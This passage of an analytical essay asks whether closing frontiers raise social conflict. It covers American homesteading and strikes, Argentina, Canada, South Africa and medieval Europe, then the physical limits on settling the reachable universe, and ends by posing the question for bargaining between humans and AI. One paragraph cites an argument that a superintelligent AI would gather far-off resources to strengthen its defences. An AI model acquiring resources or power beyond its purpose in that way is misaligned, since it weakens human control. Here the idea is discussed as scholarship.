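Defenders can answer most of these objections by limiting the thesis to what Turner, and later Murphy, Zellner and von Nardroff, said about labour in the East. Violence in Georgia or Queensland does not show that they were wrong about mill workers in Lowell. Grandin's own account of the Jacksonian vote supports them.

Slavery is harder to exclude from a thesis about class conflict in the settled regions. Nearly four million people lived in slavery in 1860, and their conflict with their owners was the sharpest class conflict in the settled South. The frontier made that conflict worse. New cotton land raised the price of enslaved workers, and between 1790 and 1860 owners and traders moved roughly a million of them from the older slave states to newer ones, breaking up many families. Defenders of the thesis could leave them out only by restricting it again,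 to free workers.

With that second restriction, the thesis is still plausible, but it applies only to one part of American society and cannot support the belief that the frontier made the country as a whole more peaceful. The land that benefited free workers in the North was also a source of violence, because the army took it from Native nations and North and South fought over it.

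## What followed when frontiers closed

The claim that conflict rose after closure is hard to test without knowing when closure happened. The traditional American date is the census year of 1890, but people kept claiming free farms for decades after that.

### Homestead claims after 1890

In 1863, the first year of the Homestead Act, settlers filed 8,223 claims, according to *History of Public Land Law Development*. They filed 61,638 in 1886 and only 33,250 in 1897, but a record 98,829 in 1902 and almost as many in 1910. The totals by decade show that 1890 was hardly the end of homesteading. The rates in the last column use the average of the census populations at the start and end of each decade.

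| Decade | Homestead claims | Claims a year per 100,000 Americans |
|---|---|---|
| 1881–1890 | about 480,000 | 85 |
| 1891–1900 | about 457,000 | 66 |
| 1901–1910 | about 832,000 | 99 |

These figures understate the drop in the 1890s because they omit claims under another law, which let settlers claim 160 acres by planting trees on part of the land. Settlers filed about 230,000 of these claims in the 1880s, but Congress repealed the law in 1891. The supply of free land therefore shrank around the time of the census, though homesteading recovered within a decade.

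The land that homesteaders came to own follows the same pattern. The totals in *Final Homestead Entries 1868-1960* imply that they gained title to 82 percent of it after 1890, with a peak of 42.5 million acres between 1911 and 1915. Many who received title in the early 1890s had filed their claims before the census, but even the share titled after 1895 is 76 percent.

Much of this later land was poor. Shetler (1974), in *Immigration restriction and the closing of the frontier*, notes that 560 million acres were still available in 1900, but most of it was desert or mineral land. In 1909 Congress doubled the size of a claim to 320 acres in much of the West, because 160 acres of dry land could not support a family. The Department of Agriculture had warned in 1906 that a recent run of wet years would not last. *History of Public Land Law Development* reports that drought followed the rush in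 Wyoming and farmers had to abandon some of their fields.

The government had also only recently taken some of the land from Native nations. Allen and Leonard (2024), in *Late Homesteading*, counted 1.27 million homesteads in 16 western states and found that 63 percent dated from after 1895. They argue that the government kept homesteading going partly to secure land it had taken on doubtful legal grounds. Homesteaders had to live on their claims, so a tribe that later won in court could expect money but not the return of its land. They also found that late homesteading was concentrated on such land. If they are right, the frontier stayed open after 1890 partly because the government kept taking Native land.

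Claims fell below 20,000 a year in 1923 and below 8,000 in 1933. For someone who wanted a free farm, the frontier closed in the 1920s or early 1930s.

The yearly figures also tend to count against Turner's belief that workers went west in hard times. Claims fell from 39,768 in 1871, two years before the Panic of 1873, to about 18,000 in 1877. During the next great depression they fell from 56,632 in 1894 to 33,250 in 1897. There are exceptions, such as 1878, when claims nearly doubled before immigration had recovered. The totals support Shannon's view that the valve worked worst when workers most needed it, though they do not show who filed the claims.

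### When westward migration fell

Homesteaders made up only part of the westward movement. The number of American farms grew by about 1.35 million in the 1870s, while settlers filed 319,000 homestead claims. Many people preferred to buy land near a railway or a market. The number of farms grew by only 556,000 in the 1880s. Some of the growth in the 1870s came from Southern plantations that landowners had divided among tenants, but the slowdown suggests that good land was becoming harder to find before 1890.

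*Restless in the Midst of Their Prosperity* (Hall and Ruggles, 2004) measured migration more directly. It used census samples from 1850 to 2000 to find the share of Americans in their fifties who lived outside the state where they were born. Looking at a single age group matters because half the population in 1850 was 18 or younger, and children have had little time to move. The method misses moves within a state and people who left and came back.

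The share of white Americans in their fifties who had moved between states was highest in the censuses from 1850 to 1880 and then fell until 1940. It was 41 percent higher in 1850 than in 1940. Hall and Ruggles conclude that Turner was right to expect migration to fall when the frontier closed, but they think white migration probably began to decline earlier, around the Civil War. Most people who move between states do so in their twenties or thirties, so a fall among people in their fifties after 1880 reflects decisions made decades before.

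They also found that white people who could not read were more likely to have moved between states than those who could before 1870, but that the mobility of those who could not read dropped sharply later in the century. If illiteracy is a fair sign of poverty, the frontier was becoming less useful to poor people well before the Census Office announced its end. Conflict over the loss of this opportunity should then have been growing since the 1870s.

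### Strikes before and after closure

American workers were striking long before most people worried about the frontier. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (1938) found 152 strikes mentioned in Philadelphia's newspapers and trade papers between 1834 and 1836, and put the number for 1853 and 1854 at about 400. Some unsuccessful strikers did leave for the frontier. When 1,700 Philadelphia shoe workers struck in 1859, about 1,000 got work at the rates they wanted, and many of the others went west.

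Four famous outbreaks of labour conflict that are often linked to the closing of the frontier do not match its date well. The railroad strike of 1877 began after a wage cut, four years into a depression and thirteen years before the 1890 census. The next great wave came in 1886, when workers across the country demanded an eight-hour day and someone threw a bomb at police in Chicago's Haymarket Square. The figures in Rosenbloom's *Work stoppages and workers involved, by major issue* add up to 611,000 workers on strike that year, the most in the 1880s. Yet settlers also filed more homestead claims in 1886 than in any other year of the nineteenth century.

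In 1892, between the census and the depression of 1893, the Carnegie company broke the steelworkers' union at Homestead, Pennsylvania, after strikers and hired guards fought a gun battle. In the Pullman strike of 1894, railroad workers across the country refused to handle the cars of George Pullman's company, which had cut wages during the depression without lowering the rents in its company town. Including a coal strike, stoppages that year involved 690,000 workers. The wage cuts explain the timing better than a shortage of land, which had been developing for years.

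Annual averages are more useful than individual strikes. By Rosenbloom's figures, about 273,000 workers a year took part in strikes between 1881 and 1890, and about 388,000 a year between 1891 and 1900, an increase of 42 percent. But on the usual estimates, the nonfarm workforce also grew by about 40 percent, so a worker was about as likely to strike after 1890 as before.

Strikes did become more common after 1900, as homesteading revived. The number of strikers peaked at 787,000 in 1903, the year after the record for homestead claims. Prosperity probably encouraged both, because it made striking less risky by leaving employers short of labour, and made it easier for settlers to pay for a farm.

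If the frontier closed in the 1920s instead, the prediction is even less accurate at first. Between 1920 and 1928, annual homestead claims fell from 48,532 to about 10,400, and annual strikes fell from 3,411 to 620. Strikes surged only in the 1930s and reached 4,720 in 1937, two years after Congress guaranteed most industrial workers the right to organise. Union organisation was the main issue in 58 percent of strikes that year, compared with 7 percent in 1881. The law and the new unions probably contributed far more to the increase than the end of homesteading did.

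The open frontier had not made American workers unusually peaceful either. According to *Notable Labor Strikes of the Gilded Age*, they had struck about as often as Europeans since the early 1880s, when reliable figures begin, and their strikes tended to last longer.

### The effects of believing that the land had gone

Many Americans thought the frontier was closing long before it did, and Wrobel traces how their anxiety turned against foreigners in the 1880s. When Turner later published his essay, Theodore Roosevelt told him that it had given shape to thought "floating around rather loosely", according to Lumen Learning.

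Foreign landlords were one target. William Scully, an Irishman with huge estates on the prairies, became so notorious that westerners used "Scullyism" to mean landlordism. Both main parties promised to restrict foreign land ownership in the 1884 election, and Congress restricted it in the western territories in 1887.

Poor immigrants were another. Shetler describes how campaigners for immigration restriction used the end of free land against them. The campaigners argued that immigrants would either take what land was left or crowd into the cities and push down wages, and that without the experience of pioneering they would never become proper Americans. Henry Cabot Lodge, then a congressman from Massachusetts, argued in 1891 that the country no longer needed immigrants to fill "endless tracts of fertile land".

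Another Massachusetts congressman, Samuel McCall, admitted in 1896 that places such as Texas still had unoccupied land, but complained that the immigrants stayed in Eastern cities anyway. If they would have gone to the cities whether or not land was available, the loss of land could not have been the reason they went.

Campaigners founded the Immigration Restriction League in 1894, and President Cleveland vetoed a literacy test for immigrants in 1897. Shetler and Wrobel treat the closing of the frontier as one of several motives for restriction, alongside racial prejudice and fear of radicals. Shetler thinks racial fears mattered more by the time Congress imposed national quotas in the 1920s.

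A few writers wanted more land instead of fewer people. In 1884 the Canadian physician Prosper Bender suggested in an American magazine that the United States take possession of Canada's Northwest. By 1890 the businessman Erastus Wiman was asking whether it was time for "the Capture of Canada". Most Americans showed little interest, and most Canadians were hostile.

Franklin Roosevelt drew a different lesson while running for president. In *Campaign Address on Progressive Government at the Commonwealth Club* (1932), a speech given in San Francisco, he argued that limited government had suited a country where western land was "substantially free" and anyone willing to work had an opportunity. He said the last frontier had now gone, and people who lost their jobs in the East could no longer start again on a western prairie. He also thought the country had built most of the industry it needed.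 He concluded that government should concentrate on distributing wealth and goods more fairly, which he called "enlightened administration".

Lodge had used the end of free land to argue for excluding people, while Roosevelt used it to argue for sharing what the country had, so the belief alone evidently did not determine how people responded. Roosevelt also concluded much too early that industry had little left to build. American output per person has grown several times over since 1932, which has made the closing of the frontier far easier to live with than he expected.

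### Argentina and Canada

Argentina had fertile plains like those of the American Midwest, but landowners had claimed most of them before many farmers arrived. In 1878 the government began selling bonds to pay for a war against the Indigenous peoples of the southern plains, and buyers could exchange the bonds for land in blocks of 2,500 hectares. By a widely quoted count, about 1,800 owners received some 42 million hectares between 1876 and 1903, an average of about 23,000 hectares each. Most immigrants who wanted to grow wheat or maize had to rent land.

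For a newcomer without capital, much of the frontier had closed by the 1880s. Serious rural conflict followed about thirty years later, in 1912, when tenant farmers around the town of Alcorta refused to work their fields until landlords lowered the rents. By then little unused land was left on the best plains. Soldiers and armed civilians killed many people during a general strike in Buenos Aires in 1919, and soldiers shot hundreds of striking ranch workers in Patagonia in 1921 and 1922.

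This sequence looks more like the prediction than anything in the American record. But the First World War had disrupted Argentina's trade, and the Russian Revolution had frightened its upper classes. The long delay also needs explaining. Export farming grew very quickly between 1880 and 1912, and wages were high enough to attract millions of Europeans. People may have tolerated the concentration of land until growth faltered.

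Canada had a similar prairie but distributed it differently. The federal government bought the Hudson's Bay Company's claim in 1870 and made treaties with the First Nations, often when hunger left them little choice. It granted 25 million acres to the Canadian Pacific Railway but offered settlers 160 acres each for a $10 fee. The main rush came between 1896 and 1914 and included several hundred thousand Americans, who needed no war to settle the frontier that Wiman had wanted to capture. By 1930, when Ottawa handed the remaining public land to the prairie provinces, most of the good land had gone.

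Drought and the Depression struck almost immediately. There was some violence, including a riot in Regina in 1935 in which two people died, but prairie farmers turned mainly to elections. They helped found a socialist party, the Co-operative Commonwealth Federation, in 1932. It won power in Saskatchewan in 1944 and introduced public hospital insurance three years later. Widespread land ownership may have helped, since farmers who had the vote and their own land could organise without first fighting a landlord. Saskatchewan is also an exception to the American pattern, in which former frontier counties are unusually hostile to redistribution.

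### South Africa and medieval Europe

White farmers in South Africa took their land from Khoekhoe, San and Xhosa people. In the eighteenth century the Dutch East India Company let a stock farmer use about 6,000 acres for a small yearly fee, and his sons expected to find farms of the same size further on. In *Processes in Development of the Southern African Frontier* (1981), the historian Hermann Giliomee distinguished an *open* frontier, where no single authority could impose its will, from a *closing* one, where one was taking control. On the open frontier, Africans and settlers fought, traded and formed alliances. As it closed, land became scarce, settlers divided into owners and landless men, and employers could use the state's power to control African workers.

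The frontier did not close on a single date. Its closure in the eastern Cape was well under way by 1812, when British troops drove about 20,000 Xhosa across the Fish River. Thousands of Afrikaners reopened the frontier in the 1830s by trekking into the interior, where land also became scarce towards the end of the century. Cattle disease and the war of 1899 to 1902 then ruined many farmers, and landless whites moved to the mining towns.

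South Africa's Natives Land Act of 1913 barred Africans, about two-thirds of the population, from buying land outside reserves that covered about seven percent of the country. In 1922 white miners rebelled over plans to replace some of them with lower-paid Black workers, and the government put down the revolt with artillery and aircraft. But white workers could vote, and the government elected in 1924 reserved more jobs for them. Settlers reduced conflict among themselves partly by giving Africans even less. Domination of this kind can keep strikes and revolts rare for a time, so a count of violent events would leave out much of the harm.

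Medieval Europe is a much older case. Archibald Lewis argued in *The Closing of the Mediaeval Frontier, 1250–1350* (1958) that Western Europe had been expanding like a frontier society for more than two centuries before 1250. Its most important frontier was the forest, marsh and fen within its own borders. Lords and churches held most of this land and often offered settlers low rents and personal freedom to clear it. Germans also settled east of the Elbe, and Christian kings conquered most of Muslim Spain. Lewis thought the end of this expansion contributed to the troubles of the fourteenth century.

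Some of the evidence fits the safety-valve thesis. By 1300 many villages were farming poor soil, and famine killed many people after the harvests failed in 1315. Peasants in Flanders rebelled from 1323 to 1328. But a colder, wetter climate also damaged harvests. The best-known revolts, in France in 1358 and in England in 1381, came after the Black Death had made land plentiful again. English landowners had responded to the shortage of workers with laws that held down wages and restricted movement. The rebels of 1381 were angry about those laws and a new tax.

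The English revolt suggests that conflict can follow when the weaker side's outside option improves and the stronger side tries to stop people from using it. Closing a frontier is only one of the changes that can upset an established bargain.

### What replaced the land

Other opportunities grew while land became scarce. The historian David Potter, whom Shetler cites, argued that cities and industry had replaced the frontier as America's main source of abundance as early as the mid-nineteenth century. If he was right, the frontier closed after most Americans had stopped depending on it.

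The wage formula used earlier, w = r + b(y − r), helps separate these replacements. In that example, a worker's wage fell from 72 to 51 when her outside option, r, fell from 60 to 30. Any of three changes would bring it back to 72. Her output, y, could rise from 100 to 170. Her share of the surplus, b, could double from 0.3 to 0.6, perhaps because she joined a union. Or her outside option could return to 60 through something such as another employer or an unemployment benefit.

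| Replacement for land | What it changes | Does it need continued invention? |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs in growing cities | r | Partly |
| Higher productivity | y | Yes, once known methods have spread |
| Unions, labour law and the vote | b | No |
| Public benefits and services | r | No |

Cities gave workers a choice of employers. The clearest example is the Great Migration of Black Americans from the South to northern and western cities between about 1915 and 1970. As Hall and Ruggles note, free Black people had never moved to western farms in large numbers. Jobs in northern factories let many of them leave the South decades after the land frontier had supposedly closed. This migration depended on factories that were hiring, not on new land. A city in an economy that has stopped growing can still offer a change of employer, though new arrivals may have to compete for a fixed number of good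 jobs.

Higher productivity did most to make up for the loss of land. Real hourly wages in American manufacturing rose by more than a third between 1890 and 1914, despite mass immigration. Invention also extended the frontier. Durum wheat helped farmers on the dry Plains, and Canada's Marquis wheat ripened early enough to escape many autumn frosts.

Growth also makes sharing easier. Suppose a rich group has 60 and a poor group has 40. If the total grows by two percent a year, it reaches about 122 after ten years, so the poor can rise to 55 while the rich still rise to 67. Without growth, giving the poor 55 would leave the rich with 45, and the rich would have a much stronger reason to resist.

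Unions and public benefits can work without growth. A government can still tax land or profits and pay everyone an income. But someone has to give up what others receive, and those who pay may be able to block the policy or reverse it later. A benefit is also less secure than a farm, because it depends on continued support from voters or officials. South Africa shows a further danger, that people with political power will share only among themselves.

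The history is therefore only partly reassuring about a society at technological maturity. Productivity growth would have largely ended, and with it the easiest way of compensating people for closed land. Redistribution and bargaining rights could continue, but they would have to survive when every gain for one group came at another's expense. None of the societies described here had to manage that for long in modern times. These conclusions about a mature society are inferred from how the replacements worked.

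### Few cases and uncertain dates

The American evidence supports or contradicts the prediction depending on which year is chosen for the frontier's closure. Strikes grew only as fast as the workforce after 1890, became rarer after 1923 and soared after 1934.

In nearly every case, the frontier closed at the same time as other shocks, such as depressions and wars. The modern cases are also not independent, since all of them sold goods on the same world markets and went through the First World War. Even if they were independent, five societies would be a small sample.

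All these frontiers also closed gradually, which gave people decades to find other work. People could still leave. Americans went to Canada, many Italians in Argentina went home, landless Afrikaners moved to Johannesburg, and medieval peasants could try to make a living in a town. The historical record therefore contains good evidence about losing one kind of outside option, but very little about losing all of them.

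## How the reachable universe could become fully claimed

A society that held the whole reachable universe would have no equivalent of the Canadian prairie to move to. Physics determines how large the reachable universe is and roughly how long settlers would need to fill it. Who would end up holding it depends on how the settlers behaved, which is much harder to predict.

### Why cosmic expansion sets a limit

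The space between distant galaxies is expanding, and the expansion is speeding up. The distance to a distant galaxy grows while a craft travels toward it, and if the distance grows quickly enough, the craft never arrives.

Cosmologists describe the stretching with a *scale factor*, a(t), which is 1 today and will be 2 when the distances between far-apart galaxies have doubled. By then, light that crosses one light-year of space will cover only half a light-year on a map of the universe as it is now. The physicist S. Jay Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, added up all the distance on today's map that light leaving now can ever cover (c is the speed of light):

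R_max = ∫ c dt / a(t), from today to the infinite future ≈ 16.6 billion light-years

Even if light travels forever, it can cover only a finite distance on today's map of the universe. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) says that distances will eventually double every 12 billion years. At that rate, light would cover about 8.7 billion light-years of today's map in the first 12 billion years, half of that in the next 12 billion, and so on, halving each time. The sum never passes 17.3 billion light-years. The real limit is slightly lower because distances are currently growing a little faster than that. Ord's figure is 16.5 billion light-years, since he used slightly different measurements of the universe.

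About 20 billion galaxies lie within the limit, fewer than 5 percent of those in the observable universe. Only light could reach all of them. Settlers who averaged half the speed of light would get half as far and could reach an eighth as many galaxies, or 2.5 billion. At a tenth of light speed, they could reach only 20 million. They would also have to travel in fairly short hops, because cosmic expansion gradually slows a coasting craft relative to the galaxies it passes. Ord estimates that relying on this effect to brake could reduce the distance they reach by up to half.

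Much of the matter settlers reached might be useless to them. Dark matter and the thin gas between galaxies make up about 98 percent of all matter, and nobody knows how to make much use of either.

### What changing dark energy would do to the limit

These figures assume that the density of *dark energy*, the unknown cause of the acceleration, will stay constant forever. Cosmologists describe dark energy with a number, w, its pressure divided by its energy density, which is exactly −1 if the density is constant. Ord explains that a w between −1 and −1/3 would still leave only a finite number of galaxies within reach. Above −1/3, the expansion would stop accelerating. The limit would then disappear because, according to *Viaggiu holographic dark energy in light of DESI DR2* (2026), a horizon of this kind exists only in an accelerating universe.

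The main evidence that w is changing comes from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which maps millions of galaxies from a telescope in Arizona. *Extended Dark Energy analysis using DESI DR2 BAO measurements* (2025) combined that map with measurements of the Big Bang's afterglow and allowed w to vary linearly with the universe's size. The result differed from constant dark energy by about three standard deviations. If dark energy were constant, chance would produce a gap that large about once in 370 tries, and physicists normally require five standard deviations to claim a discovery. Decisive tests will need other kinds of measurement, including data from the Euclid and Rubin telescopes.

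In the best fits, dark energy is weakening. If w kept rising along the fitted line, it would eventually pass −1/3, and no galaxy would be permanently out of reach. But the line summarises how the universe has expanded so far, and the data don't show that dark energy will follow it for the next hundred billion years. If w levelled off below −1/3, there would still be a limit, at a somewhat greater distance. The best working figure is still 16.6 billion light-years, though it is less secure than when Olson calculated it.

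### On paper, by occupation or by expansion

People could claim all of the reachable universe on paper before anyone had left the solar system. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states from claiming celestial bodies as national territory, but a later treaty could assign every reachable galaxy to somebody in advance, much as Argentina assigned its plains before settlers arrived.

A claim on paper holds only if other people respect it. In Argentina, soldiers and courts could enforce a title. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) found it hard to see how anyone could enforce property rights in an unoccupied star system, because enforcers could not travel faster than light to stop a trespasser. Sending guards ahead might solve this problem, but the guards would then be occupying the system.

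*Physical occupation* takes far longer. Settlers who averaged a tenth of light speed could cross the Milky Way in about a million years. According to Ord, travellers at a constant speed would need about 30 billion years to reach half the galaxies they could ever reach, 60 billion to reach 90 percent and 100 billion to reach 99 percent.

In the meantime, cosmic expansion carries about three galaxies out of reach every year. Ord estimates that waiting a million years would lose about 0.02 percent of the reachable galaxies, a billion years about 20 percent, and ten billion years about 80 percent. He concludes there is little reason to hurry, since even a tiny improvement in safety or speed would justify a delay of many years.

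Closure by cosmic expansion differs from closure by treaty or occupation because nobody gains the territory. Parties can renegotiate a treaty, and an occupied system might change hands, but no agreement or war can bring back a galaxy that has moved out of reach. A date for closure would be at least as ambiguous as 1890, the date given for the closing of the American frontier, because if everyone respected a treaty, the reachable universe could be fully claimed tens of billions of years before settlers had occupied it.

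### Growth fades long before closure

New territory stops adding much to a growing society very early in this process. Suppose settlers spread out from one star in all directions at constant speed v. After t years they fill a sphere of radius vt and volume (4/3)π(vt)³. This volume grows at a fractional rate of 3/t per year. The speed cancels out, so faster craft give the settlers more space but do not stop the growth rate from falling.

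The table also gives the share of settlers near the edge, assuming they spread evenly and the colonization front moves at nearly the speed of light.

| Years since settlement began | Growth in volume per year | Settlers within 10 light-years of the edge |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 27% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 0.003% |

The settled area of the United States grew by about 2.2 percent a year in the 1880s. The growth rate of a sphere of settlement would fall below that after about 140 years, when almost the whole universe would still be empty.

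Real growth would be less smooth. The Milky Way is a thin disc, and the nearest large galaxy is about 2.5 million light-years away. Settling that galaxy might double a society's resources, but a doubling over 2.5 million years averages only about 0.00003 percent a year. Cosmic expansion slows growth further because galaxies move apart, so a journey of the same length covers less of the distance between them. The fraction 3/t is therefore an upper limit on the growth rate, and it would still apply if dark energy faded.

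A population that grows by a fixed percentage each year will eventually outgrow the space it can settle, even if it expands at the speed of light. To grow by a fraction g each year without becoming more crowded, it must increase its settled volume by the same fraction. The volume of a sphere of radius R whose edge moves outward at the speed of light, c, grows by a fraction 3c/R a year, so the population can sustain its growth rate only until R reaches 3c/g. At 2 percent annual growth, that radius is 150 light-years.

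This is the *light cage*. The astrophysicist Sebastian von Hoerner calculated in 1975 that humans would reach it around 2500. Mullan and Haqq-Misra updated his work in *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2018). They give his radius as about 50 parsecs (160 light-years) for growth of 2 percent. With more recent growth rates of 0.87 to 1.23 percent, the radius is 70 to 100 parsecs (about 230 to 330 light-years), and humans would reach it between 2900 and 3400. By then they might occupy about 100,000 worlds.

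Settlers could keep spreading beyond the cage, but their numbers would have to grow more slowly or their worlds would have to become more crowded. In some of the projections that Mullan and Haqq-Misra use, the population levels off before settlers reach the cage, so the problem never arises.

### Few settlers live near the edge

A frontier could still help people by giving them somewhere to go, even if it added little to the total. But in an evenly settled sphere with a radius of 1,000 light-years, only about 3 percent of settlers live within 10 light-years of the edge, and half of all settlers live more than 200 light-years from it. If the front is already moving as fast as any craft can go, someone who starts behind it can never reach it.

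The American frontier advanced slowly enough that a family with money could catch up with it by train. In space, the frontier could close for most settlers while the reachable universe was still nearly empty, because their neighbours would already have taken the systems those settlers could get to.

### Settlements that can never signal home

Distance also limits how much the founders of a civilization could know about it. Olson treats the 16.6 billion light-years as a limit on the combined length of journeys and messages, counting each by how far light could travel in the same time. Suppose the front moves at half the speed of light and reaches a galaxy 5 billion light-years away. Light could have gone 10 billion light-years during the voyage, so 6.6 billion remain. The settlers can send a message home, which uses another 5 billion, but a reply would never reach them. At a galaxy 6 billion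 light-years away, the voyage uses 12 billion and leaves 4.6 billion, so a message from the settlers would never reach home.

More generally, if R_n is the greatest distance at which a new settlement and its home galaxy can exchange n messages in turn, then

R_n/v + nR_n = R_max

where v is now the settlers' speed as a fraction of the speed of light. Solving for R_n and comparing volumes gives the share of the final civilization that can exchange at least n messages:

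V_n/V_0 = 1/(1 + vn)³

With v = 0.5 and n = 1, this fraction is 1/1.5³, or about 30 percent. Signals from the other 70 percent of the final volume can never reach home.

| Speed of the front | Final radius (billion light-years) | Can never signal home | Can signal home and get a reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of light speed | 1.7 | 25% | 58% |
| 20% | 3.3 | 42% | 36% |
| 50% | 8.3 | 70% | 13% |
| Nearly 100% | 16.6 | 88% | 4% |

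Faster settlers claim much more territory, but a smaller share of it stays in contact with the place they came from. Nearby galaxies can exchange many more messages than distant ones. Olson estimates that the Milky Way could exchange about 2,770 messages with NGC 300, a galaxy 6 million light-years away, and about 70 with a supercluster 230 million light-years away.

This weakens any attempt to divide the universe by treaty in advance. If a treaty awarded one party a galaxy 7 billion light-years away, and the settlers travelled at half the speed of light, nobody on Earth could ever find out who had taken it. Neighbouring settlements could still watch one another, so the treaty might survive if they chose to enforce it. Olson does not discuss treaties, so this argument is an inference from his geometry.

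Olson discusses why anyone would settle places they could never hear from. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that even a superintelligent AI that cared only about its home planet would gather resources from far away to improve its calculations and defences. Olson points out that resources from beyond R_1 could never help such an AI, so it should stop there and leave up to seven-eighths of the possible volume unsettled. But expansion would continue to the limit if the settlers in each galaxy had their own reasons to move on to the next. Part of the reachable universe could remain unclaimed for ever if the founders' purposes were local and their settlers stayed loyal to them.

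### Hanson's colonization model

Hanson's model suggests why loyalty of that kind might not last. His settlers spread between *oases*, places such as stars with plenty of useful matter and energy. A craft that he calls a *seed* lands at an oasis, builds up an economy there and launches more seeds. Hanson, in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), retold the model for general readers and added several details. It rests on these assumptions:

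- Technology has almost stopped improving, and everyone has roughly equal access to it.
- Nothing travels faster than light, and a seed is more likely to fail the further it flies.
- The first seed to reach an oasis gets it.
- Settlers differ in how they behave, and their descendants tend to behave as they did.
- Neighbouring oases gain little by developing their resources together.
- No central authority can hold the settlers to a common plan.

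Under these conditions, the people at the front will be those whose habits carry them outward fastest. Suppose two groups leave home at the same time. Both hop 10 light-years at a time at half the speed of light, so each flight takes 20 years. The first group spends 80 years building up each colony before launching again, and the second spends 60. The first advances 10 light-years a century and the second 12.5. After 10,000 years, the first group has reached 1,000 light-years from home and the second 1,250. Only the second group has reached the outer shell, which contains almost half of the settled volume.

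This can happen even if nobody wants a race. The slower group may be happy where it is, but it will have no influence over the shell. The same sorting then happens again among the faster settlers' descendants.

A colony can launch too early, when it has only a few seeds to send and most of them will fail on the way. Hanson calculates that at the leading edge, an average of one seed from each colony survives to found another. If more survived, some settlers could have pulled ahead by trading a few seeds for more speed. Settlers at the edge would therefore put nearly all their resources into the next launch and little into comfort or the condition of the places they left.

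Those who fall behind find the best oases taken, and after a long flight a seed may reach an oasis that others have already settled. In the model, they respond by staying longer at each stop and sending more seeds over shorter distances at lower speeds, and each generation then falls further behind.

In principle, a single ship could overtake the front, because building up colonies slows the front down. A ship moving at 60 percent of the speed of light would take 2,000 years to catch a front that started 200 light-years ahead and moved at 50 percent. But it would have to fly 1,200 light-years without stopping, and the chance of failure grows with the distance.

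This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption about neighbouring oases. Historically, people well behind a frontier often competed successfully with those on it, partly because large cities and firms were more productive. Hanson acknowledges this and assumes that no such advantages would exist between stars. If they did, old regions near the centre might remain rich enough to control what happened further out. He gave at least a 5 percent chance that his assumptions would fit at least 5 percent of our descendants.

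### Could the first settlers keep what they took?

Hanson assumes that occupied oases are easy to defend. An invader has to carry its forces across light-years of space, while the defenders can use everything they have built at the oasis, so conquest would use up more resources than it gained. The first settlers, who stayed behind as the front passed, could then hold their territory indefinitely.

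Destroying an oasis might take fewer resources than conquering it. Hanson allows that long-distance weapons could be within an attacker's means, although an attacker who used them would probably not gain the oasis's resources. A holder safe from conquest could therefore still be threatened with destruction, which would affect any bargain it made after closure.

He does not derive either claim, and nobody knows what weapons a mature technology would allow. If attack took fewer resources than defence, the reachable universe might not be fully claimed even after settlers had occupied every system in it, unless they also recognised one another's rights. Territory would keep changing hands, and a newcomer with enough force could still get some.

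The two versions of the model also differ on what the front leaves behind. In 1998, Hanson expected settlers to use up the best systems and hurry on, leaving large quiet regions with vast unused resources. Ten years later, he thought it likely that a few colonists would stay and that their descendants would soon develop almost every nearby oasis.

If his earlier version is right, the front could pass through a galaxy and leave most of its poorer systems free for latecomers. These systems would give them a poor outside option, like the dry land still open in the American West after 1890. If his later version is right, even the poor systems would soon be claimed.

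### Borders with alien civilizations

Humans may also find that another civilization has already claimed part of the reachable universe. Olson (2017), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, worked out where the border would fall if two civilizations expanded at the same speed and each kept every galaxy it reached first. The two fronts would meet along a bowl-shaped surface, called a *hyperboloid*, that curves around the civilization that started later.

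The earlier civilization would be much closer than it looked. Suppose that just as humans are ready to leave, astronomers see one beginning to expand 3 billion light-years away. It has kept spreading while that light travelled to Earth, so at 90 percent of light speed, its front has already covered 2.7 billion light-years. If humans expanded at the same speed, the two fronts would meet halfway across the remaining 300 million light-years, only 150 million light-years from Earth.

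Humans could still expand in the opposite direction. If both sides travelled at half the speed of light, Olson's volume formula implies that humans would keep about 35 percent of the territory they could otherwise have settled. That share falls to 16 percent at three-quarters of light speed and 6 percent at nine-tenths. Above roughly three-quarters of light speed, faster craft leave the latecomer with less territory in total, because the other side has been using equally fast craft for longer. A greater distance between the two helps surprisingly little. Humans would end up with only about twice as much territory if the neighbour were 8 billion light-years away as they would if it were just outside our supercluster.

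Two earlier civilizations could enclose humans completely, so that humans would reach a border in every direction. This would happen if both were visible 3 billion light-years away, in directions at right angles to each other, and all three civilizations expanded faster than about 76 percent of light speed.

Astronomers have not found any civilization of this kind, which is weak evidence against very fast ones, because their fronts would arrive soon after their first light. Ord adds that a patient civilization could delay visible activity in each galaxy until the light from it could no longer warn others. Olson calculates how much a latecomer could take without displacing anyone, leaving out trade, sharing and war between the two sides. A cosmic frontier might therefore close for humans in the same way as an earthly one, because others had already claimed the territory.

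### When galaxy groups lose contact

Gravity holds the Milky Way, Andromeda and about fifty smaller galaxies together in the Local Group, while the expansion of the universe carries other groups away. Ord calculates that in about 150 billion years, even light leaving the Local Group will be unable to reach the nearest of them. He cites earlier estimates of 100 billion and 175 billion years. Travellers limited to 2 percent of light speed would be unable to reach it after about 80 billion years.

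Other groups and clusters will become isolated at around the same time. Anyone in the Local Group would then have access to 55 galaxies out of the 20 billion that are reachable today. Some clusters elsewhere have a thousand galaxies or more, so their inhabitants would start with far more resources.

Settlers who saw this coming could try to bring extra matter home first. Ord's generous upper bound on what one place could gather is about 2 billion galaxies' worth, because anything more than halfway to today's limit is too far away to fetch. The approaching deadline could set off a last scramble for matter that was unclaimed or held by others. This is an inference from the physics, and the scramble would be worthwhile only if moving matter between groups took fewer resources than the matter was worth.

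Isolation would bring some safety, because no war, ideology or disaster could spread from one group to another. Ord suggests that each group might also have more freedom to run its own affairs. But nobody could emigrate from their group, and no new resources could arrive from outside. Stars may keep forming for 1 trillion to 100 trillion years. Even if star formation ends after 1 trillion years, a society that lasted until then would spend about 85 percent of its future in isolation.

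## Would open space ease bargaining between humans and AI?

Early in space settlement, nearly all of the reachable universe would still be unclaimed. If the safety-valve thesis applies to space, humans and AI systems should find it easiest to live together during this period. The hope that space will relieve conflict is older than modern AI, though, and its first advocates had only human settlers in mind.

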